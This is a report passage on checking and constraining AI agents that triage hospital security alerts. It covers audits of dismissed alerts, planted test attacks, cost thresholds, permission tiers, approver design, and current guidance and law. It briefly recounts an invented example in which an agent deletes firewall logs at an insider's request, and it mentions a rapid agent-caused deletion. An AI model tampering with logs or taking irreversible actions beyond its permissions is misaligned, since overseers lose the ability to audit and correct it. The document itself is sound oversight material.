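Confidence figures used to decide when to abstain can fail on the cases that matter most. AIDA's Adversary rates the strength of its own challenge from 0 to 1. The rating was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the Judge overturned the verdict and at most 0.2 in all the others, which included all seven missed attacks. A rule that sent strongly challenged verdicts to an analyst would have caught none of those attacks.

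Disagreement between different methods may be a better signal. Suppose a SOC ran all five of the original ALERT-BENCH approaches and dismissed an alert only when all five did. Based on the published totals, this rule would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with 134 for the best approach alone. It would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to analysts, who would have read 27% of the sample in total. AIDA did better on both counts, but the rule is easy to understand and works with tools that a SOC may already own. The rule would still have missed the 26 attack alerts that all five approaches dismissed.

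### Auditing a sample of dismissed alerts

The methods above test one output at a time. To learn how many attacks an AI misses overall, a hospital can have analysts investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts from scratch.

Suppose analysts check 300 dismissals and find no attacks. If a share *q* of all dismissals were attacks, the chance that a random sample of *n* would contain none is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

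With *q* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. A clean audit therefore rules out a rate much above 1% with 95% confidence, but it is still compatible with a rate of about 1%. That would mean 100 missed attacks in 10,000 dismissals. (A useful shortcut is that a clean sample of *n* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*.)

This is weak evidence because attacks are rare. In the example SOC, only 50 of the 10,000 alerts came from attacks. If a system dismissed all 10,000, there would still be about a 22% chance that the audit would find no misses. A sample of 300 dismissals would have only a 14% chance of including any of the five attacks that the AI in the example missed. To show that fewer than one dismissal in 2,000 is an attack, analysts would have to check about 6,000 dismissals and find no attacks.

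The calculation also assumes that the analysts never overlook an attack. If they missed 46% of attacks, as analysts in Bono's phishing trial did when shown the agent's wrong benign verdicts, a clean audit of 300 could still leave up to about 184 attacks in 10,000 dismissals. If they missed 17%, as analysts working without the agent did, it could leave up to about 120. Auditors should therefore record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

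A hospital can find more errors for the same effort by also sampling the riskiest dismissals. In ALERT-BENCH, 18.4% of the alerts dismissed after only empty searches were attacks, compared with about 9% of other dismissed alerts (calculated from the published scores). Alerts on dispensing servers also deserve extra checks because a missed attack there could do more harm. The hospital should report these results separately, since a high-risk sample will overstate the error rate for all dismissals.

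### Planting test attacks

A hospital with too few real attacks to test an AI on can stage its own. Its testers might run a harmless script that behaves like an intruder's, or log in to a test account from two distant cities within an hour. They know which events are staged attacks, so they can measure recall directly.

Suppose the testers plant 59 attacks and the system catches all of them. If its true recall were only 95%, the chance of a perfect result would be

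0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 4.8%.

The result therefore supports a recall of at least 95% at 95% confidence. Stronger claims need many more tests, and a miss raises the number again:

| Recall to support, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real attacks and differ enough from one another. Running the same phishing email 59 times is closer to one test than to 59. Similarly, a test set of only web scans would have made AIDA look nearly perfect, although it missed four of the five attack alerts that were not web scans.

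Suppose 40% of real attacks resemble the planted ones, and the system catches 95% of those but only half of the rest. Its true recall is then 68%. Testers can reduce this problem by copying methods from recent attacks on hospitals and by including quiet intrusions that set off only one or two alerts. They can't remove it, because the next attacker may use a method nobody thought to test.

Planted attacks can reveal when an attack sets off no alert, which a sample of dismissed alerts cannot. The testers know the attack took place, so they can find out whether the detection software failed or a log was missing. Sampling dismissals has the advantage of using the hospital's real traffic, including intrusions that nobody would have thought to stage. Hospitals should use both methods if they have the resources.

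The tests also need repeating, because a vendor can change the model or its instructions at any time, and the 59 successes would then apply only to the old version. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) is voluntary guidance from a coalition of American healthcare organisations, and it covers AI for email filtering and threat detection. It recommends that hospitals ask for the vendor's test documents, try the product in a staging environment (a separate copy of the systems that patients don't depend on) and validate it again after updates. If updates are monthly, repeating the 59 tests each time means 708 tests a year, so the hospital would need to automate most of them. It would also need to change them often enough that the vendor doesn't end up tuning its product to pass.

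## Deciding which actions may follow from an AI output

Even after careful checks, an analyst often has to act on incomplete evidence. A hospital can prepare by deciding in advance how likely an attack must be before staff take each kind of action. Isolating an office laptop by mistake does much less harm than isolating a medication server, so it should require less certainty.

### How likely an attack must be before acting is worthwhile

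Let *p* be the probability that an alert comes from a real attack, *W* the cost of acting wrongly and *M* the cost of failing to act. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, because it does harm only when there is no attack. Doing nothing costs *pM* on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The costs can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. The figures below are invented:

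| Machine | *W* | *M* | Isolate if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Medication server | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Medication server, when the intruder could spread to the whole hospital | 50 | 200 | 20% |

Isolating the server interrupts drug orders even when the attack is real, so *M* should be the harm of leaving the attack running minus the harm of isolating the server. The last row shows how much the answer depends on *M*. A hospital that expects an intruder to spread from the server should isolate it on much weaker evidence.

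A SOC usually has options between isolating a machine and doing nothing. In the dispensing-server example, it could block the outside address and leave the cabinets running. Suppose a mistaken block does 1 unit of harm, a correct one prevents 60% of the harm from an attack, and the alert has an 18.4% chance of being a real attack, like the alarms in the example SOC. With *M* at 20, the average harm is 3.7 for doing nothing, 2.3 for the block and 40.8 for isolation. Because the block already prevents most of the harm, isolation would be the best option only if the chance of a real attack were above 86%, a higher threshold than if the SOC couldn't block the address.

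### Where the probabilities and costs come from

The rule requires probabilities that match observed frequencies. Among alerts that a system rates at 70%, about 70% should turn out to be attacks. A language model's stated confidence may not match these frequencies. For example, AIDA's first agent gave one false alarm a confidence of 95%.

A hospital can instead use its own records to estimate how likely an alarm is to be real. In the example SOC, that estimate is 18.4% for any new alarm, regardless of the confidence figure the agent attaches to it. This is high enough to justify isolating a laptop but far too low to justify isolating the medication server.

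This average may still be wrong for a particular kind of machine, and alarms on medication servers are rare. Suppose 12 of a hospital's 20 alarms on clinical servers were real. The true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so the hospital can't tell whether it is above 71%. If 60 of 100 alarms were real, the range would narrow to between 50% and 69%, entirely below 71%, and the hospital would know that an alarm alone was not enough. Few hospitals will ever have 100 such alarms, so they will usually need evidence about the particular case for clinical servers.

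Security staff can estimate some of the costs, but they seldom know what a ward does when a system stops. Pharmacists and nurses know this, and they don't need to put a price on a delayed dose because only the ratio of the two costs matters. Based on the figures in the table, the hospital would accept up to 20 mistaken laptop isolations for every attack it stopped. For the medication server, it would have to stop at least five attacks for every two mistaken isolations, and a pharmacist can judge whether that ratio is reasonable.

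The harm from isolating a dispensing server also depends on the time of day. Cabinets that hold their current orders may be adequate for an hour at 3 a.m. but not during the morning drug round. If an agent wrongly isolates ten servers in one night, the harm may be far more than ten times that of a single mistake, because the few pharmacists on duty have to help every ward at once.

### Permissions that match the harm of a mistake

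A hospital can turn these costs into permissions. On the dispensing server, they might look like this:

| Permission | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search the server and firewall logs | The agent |
| Small, reversible action | Block the outside address for an hour | The agent, under a rule the hospital approved in advance |
| Action with wider effects | Disable the manufacturer's account, which may also serve other equipment | A named analyst |
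| Disconnecting clinical equipment | Isolate the server | A named person, after a call to the pharmacy and the ward |
| Irreversible change | Wipe the server or delete its logs | A person, who also carries it out |

The login system and the network should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore or misread a written instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an invented example in which a company grants an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. Without permission to change logs, it could not have altered them, however the request was worded.

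Whether an action can be reversed is a useful test, but a hospital should consider the effects on patients as well as on machines. An analyst can reconnect an isolated server in minutes, but that does not undo a dose a patient missed while the server was offline. A better test is whether staff would notice the mistake and undo it before the ward needed the system. Isolating a laptop in the finance office passes this test easily, but isolating a server that an intensive care unit relies on may not.

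When an action affects many machines, the agent should start with one, wait, and check that the machine and the work that depends on it are still running. A cap on how many machines the agent can isolate per hour would limit the damage if it made the same mistake everywhere. Once it reached the cap, the agent would have to stop and call a person. But a fast attack could require more isolations than the cap allows, so somebody must always be on duty to lift it.

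Hospitals also need a tested way to recover from every action. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) asks them to test their manual fallback procedures at least once a year and make sure staff can carry them out. The procedures are meant for the failure of an AI system, but a ward that has practised dispensing by hand can also cope when an AI disconnects its server. The Council also wants hospitals to be able to halt an agent partway through a series of actions, hold its remaining actions, and record its state. A halt works only if the agent pauses between steps, and it would have been little help at PocketOS, where the whole deletion took nine seconds.

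Before anyone disconnects a clinical device, someone should call the ward. A nurse there can help determine whether the alert is real, and can also say which patients depend on the device and whether the ward can manage without it for an hour.

Permissions usually cover what an agent does, but closing an alert can be just as consequential. The cost rule applies here too, with *W* as the burden of having an analyst read one more harmless alert. Suppose *W* is 0.01, a hundredth of its value for a mistaken laptop isolation. Reading an alert is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.05% chance of being an attack. In the example SOC, five of the 9,756 dismissed alerts were attacks, which is also about 0.05%. Reading all of them would roughly break even if the analysts never missed an attack. Analysts who defer to the agent would catch fewer, so the hospital would do better to have them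 read only the riskier dismissed alerts.

### What an approver needs to see

Approval protects patients only if the approver refuses most of the wrong requests. Suppose an approver allows a share *a* of the requests that involve real attacks and a share *b* of those that are false alarms. Among the requests that get through,

odds of a real attack = odds before approval × *a*/*b*.

The example SOC has 45 real attacks for every 199 false alarms, so an alarm has an 18.4% chance of being real (odds of about 0.23). Isolating the medication server requires a chance of at least 71% (odds of 2.5). To reach that, the approver would have to be about 11 times as likely to approve isolation for a real attack as for a false alarm. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts agreed with 88% of correct malicious verdicts and 54% of wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.6. An approver with that ratio would raise the chance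 of a real attack to 27%. Judging emails is different from judging servers, so this is only a rough guide, but 27% is far below the required 71%.

A phone call could do much better because it brings in new evidence. Suppose that a call to the ward or the manufacturer exposes 95% of false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of real attacks. These rates are invented, but they would raise the chance of a real attack to 81%. The table gives the average cost per alarm of each approach, using the same costs as before and ignoring any delay:

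| Response to an alarm | Office laptop | Medication server |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Isolate at once | 0.8 | 40.8 |
| Isolate if an analyst approves | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| Isolate unless a phone call clears the alarm | 0.2 | 2.2 |

For the laptop, requiring an analyst's approval is slightly worse than isolating it automatically, because the analyst sometimes refuses when the attack is real. For the server, requiring approval is better than automatic isolation but much worse than doing nothing. A hospital that requires a person's approval for its most dangerous actions could therefore still make things worse, unless that person has a real chance of spotting a mistake.

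An approver has a better chance if the request includes:

- the original records behind the verdict, and every search the agent ran, including those that failed or found nothing;
- the most likely innocent explanation, and what would confirm it;
- the exact machine or account, what it does, and which wards depend on it at that moment;
- a milder action that might be enough;
- how to reverse the action, how long that takes, and what will happen if nobody answers the request.

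The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents show the sources for the key parts of an answer, and that organisations check critical points against several sources. The approver, like an auditor, should record their own initial opinion before seeing the agent's conclusion.

An approver also needs time. If the 244 alarms in the example SOC all arrived in one day, the approver would get a request about every six minutes, and many people would soon start approving them out of habit. A hospital can check for this by sending a few deliberately wrong requests, stopping any that get through before they take effect, and counting how many the approvers allow, which measures *b* directly.

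Each approval should cover one action and then expire. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about systems that check permission only when they start up, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. If an analyst approves one isolation at 2:10 a.m., a second at 4:00 a.m. should require a new approval.

### The dispute over automatic response

Some security experts want AI to contain attacks much faster than people can. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Baig told the June conference that hospitals must use AI to find and contain threats sooner, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation. He gave no figures for how fast attacks now move. The article cites research by the security company Proofpoint, which found that 93% of healthcare organisations suffered at least one cyberattack in 2025, with an average of 43 each, but these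 figures measure how often attacks happen, not how fast they move.

Even so, there is a good argument for automatic action, because attackers also use agents. The American Hospital Association (AHA) lists an FBI report from 13 November about criminals using ARTEX, a freely available agent built on a language model. An agent can try one machine after another while an analyst is still reading the first alert. Many small hospitals have no security staff on duty at night, so without automatic containment an attack may continue until morning. By then the hospital may have to shut down its whole network, as the one in Mississippi did, which would harm far more patients than isolating one machine by mistake.

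Demain takes the opposing view, and his point about incomplete data matters more once an agent can act. If the agent has no record that a server supplies the dispensing cabinets, it can't work out what harm isolating the server would do. Without a measured error rate, nobody can judge whether an alarm is strong enough to act on. Attackers could also use automatic responses against the hospital by faking the activity that triggers isolation.

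Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the compliance software company IO, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI could improve incident response but couldn't make up for weak governance or overstretched teams. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells help with governance, but a pre-approved action does depend on an accurate equipment list and on someone reviewing what the agent did.

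Both sides are partly right, and the figures suggest that the best action depends on the device and how fast the attack moves. For the office laptop, calling first is better than isolating at once only if the attack does less than 3.4 of its possible 20 units of harm during the wait. If an attack moves quickly, the hospital should isolate the laptop first and call afterwards. For the medication server, isolating at once is the worst option however fast the attack moves. Calling first is better than doing nothing as long as the attack does less than about 8.4 units of harm during the wait.

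Approving reversible actions in advance can therefore settle much of the dispute. An agent could isolate office laptops and block outside addresses immediately, while a person makes phone calls before anyone disconnects a clinical system. A temporary block also limits the harm done during those calls.

This works only if the hospital lists the machines that the agent may isolate and makes it ask about any others. If the hospital listed only the machines that the agent may not isolate, the agent could isolate a forgotten dispensing server without asking. The disadvantage of listing permitted machines is that an intruder who reaches unlisted equipment gains time, and that equipment is probably the hardest to monitor.

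A reversible action that leaves a clinical server running may not be enough if an intruder is on it at 3 a.m. and nobody answers the phone. The hospital has to decide beforehand what the agent should do in that case. Isolation may be the right default for a server that could give an intruder access to the whole hospital, but if the attack would probably stay on one server, it may be better to leave that server running and keep calling. The agent can't decide this from the logs, because the choice depends on how long each ward can manage by hand.

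### What current guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, is the most detailed government advice on agents (CISA, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

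Their main recommendations on approval are:

- People who design or run the system should decide when an agent needs approval. The agent should not decide this for itself.
- Organisations should classify each action by its impact, its likelihood and whether they can reverse it.
- A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, including system resets and the deletion of critical records.
- Agents should start with little access and gain more only as continuous evaluation supports it. Organisations should take access away again after failures.
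- An agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the case to a person.

This supports the permission levels above, but the advice is hard to apply literally in a SOC. Security logs often contain sensitive information, and wrongly closing an alert can be a high-risk decision even though the agent has changed nothing. Stopping when uncertain can also be unsafe, because the attack may continue while the case waits for an analyst. The agencies also suggest that several agents could jointly approve moderate-risk actions, but this would add little protection if the agents all read the same misleading log.

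The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide is more specific about healthcare. It requires human approval before an agent changes a patient's record, submits a clinical order, contacts a patient or does anything that is hard to reverse, among other actions. How much approval depends on the system's risk tier:

| Risk tier | What the Council asks for |
|---|---|
| Critical | A person approves every consequential action |
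| High | A person approves categories of consequential action, and the system logs each one |
| Medium | The agent may carry out routine actions that the hospital has approved in advance, with periodic review |

The guide is voluntary, so even its "must" requirements have no legal force. Its list of actions that need approval also omits two that matter to security teams, isolating a device and disabling an account, and an analyst could argue that both are easy to reverse.

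The suggested scoring could make this worse. A hospital gives each AI system 0 to 3 points on each of five factors: patient safety, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity and risk of bias. An agent that can disconnect a medication server on its own might get 3 points for patient safety, 3 for autonomy and 2 for data sensitivity, but none for influence on clinical decisions or risk of bias. Its total of 8 would put it in the medium tier, where pre-approved actions can run automatically.

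The guide's policy template uses a different classification, which puts anything involving "life-safety" in the critical tier. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's earlier guide on outside vendors also rates AI as critical if it may act almost autonomously in ways that affect patients' lives or safety. If these methods give different tiers, a hospital should use the higher one, because low scores on irrelevant questions can hide a serious danger when points are added up.

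The vendor guide's appendix on verification covers testing whole systems and their updates, not checking individual outputs. Its most useful warning for a SOC is that vendors' updates sometimes reset a hospital's settings to the defaults. An update could therefore remove the requirement for a phone call before an agent isolates a clinical server, and staff might not notice until the agent acted. The Council asks hospitals to recheck their settings after every update and to plan for the period before they have restored them. Limiting the agent to reading logs during that period would be safest.

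The Council also suggests that vendors give 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of urgent security patches. Such notice is reasonable for a new model, but a threat-detection product may update its rules several times a day, and waiting 72 hours could leave the hospital exposed to a new attack. It makes more sense to install those updates on a few non-clinical machines first. A staged release could have greatly limited the damage from the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024.

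More specific guidance may follow. The Health Sector Coordinating Council announced plans for playbooks on security operations and on recovery from AI-related incidents in its *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025). According to Digital Health Insights (2026), nearly 100 members of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, are working on playbooks for security chiefs at hospitals and insurers, which the group aims to release by the end of 2026.

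### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy and oversight duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure this. The Act sets no minimum accuracy figure, so a buyer would still need to ask for recall and precision on data like its own.

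Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night-shift analyst who is not allowed to refuse an isolation would lack that authority.

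Tools used only for cybersecurity mostly fall outside these duties. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain critical infrastructure, but recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent that only triages security alerts is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, although recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and are not binding.

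Software that watches staff for drug theft or snooping in records may be different, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. A program that scores nurses for possible theft seems to fit that description. A vendor could call it a security product, but the recital on cybersecurity concerns infrastructure and would not obviously exempt it.

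The high-risk duties will also apply later than planned. Amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses, including worker monitoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

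In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to protect the confidentiality and availability of electronic patient information, and to have a procedure for reaching necessary records in an emergency. An agent that mistakenly locks doctors out of records could therefore create a legal problem as well as a clinical one. The rule sets no accuracy standard for security software.

The US health department proposed a major revision in January 2025. It would require hospitals to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their network, divide the network into segments, and have written procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours. The inventory and map would help with Demain's objection, since an agent could look up what depends on a server before isolating it. The revision was still a proposal at the end of 2025, so hospitals should check with the department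 whether it has become final before treating its terms as legal duties.
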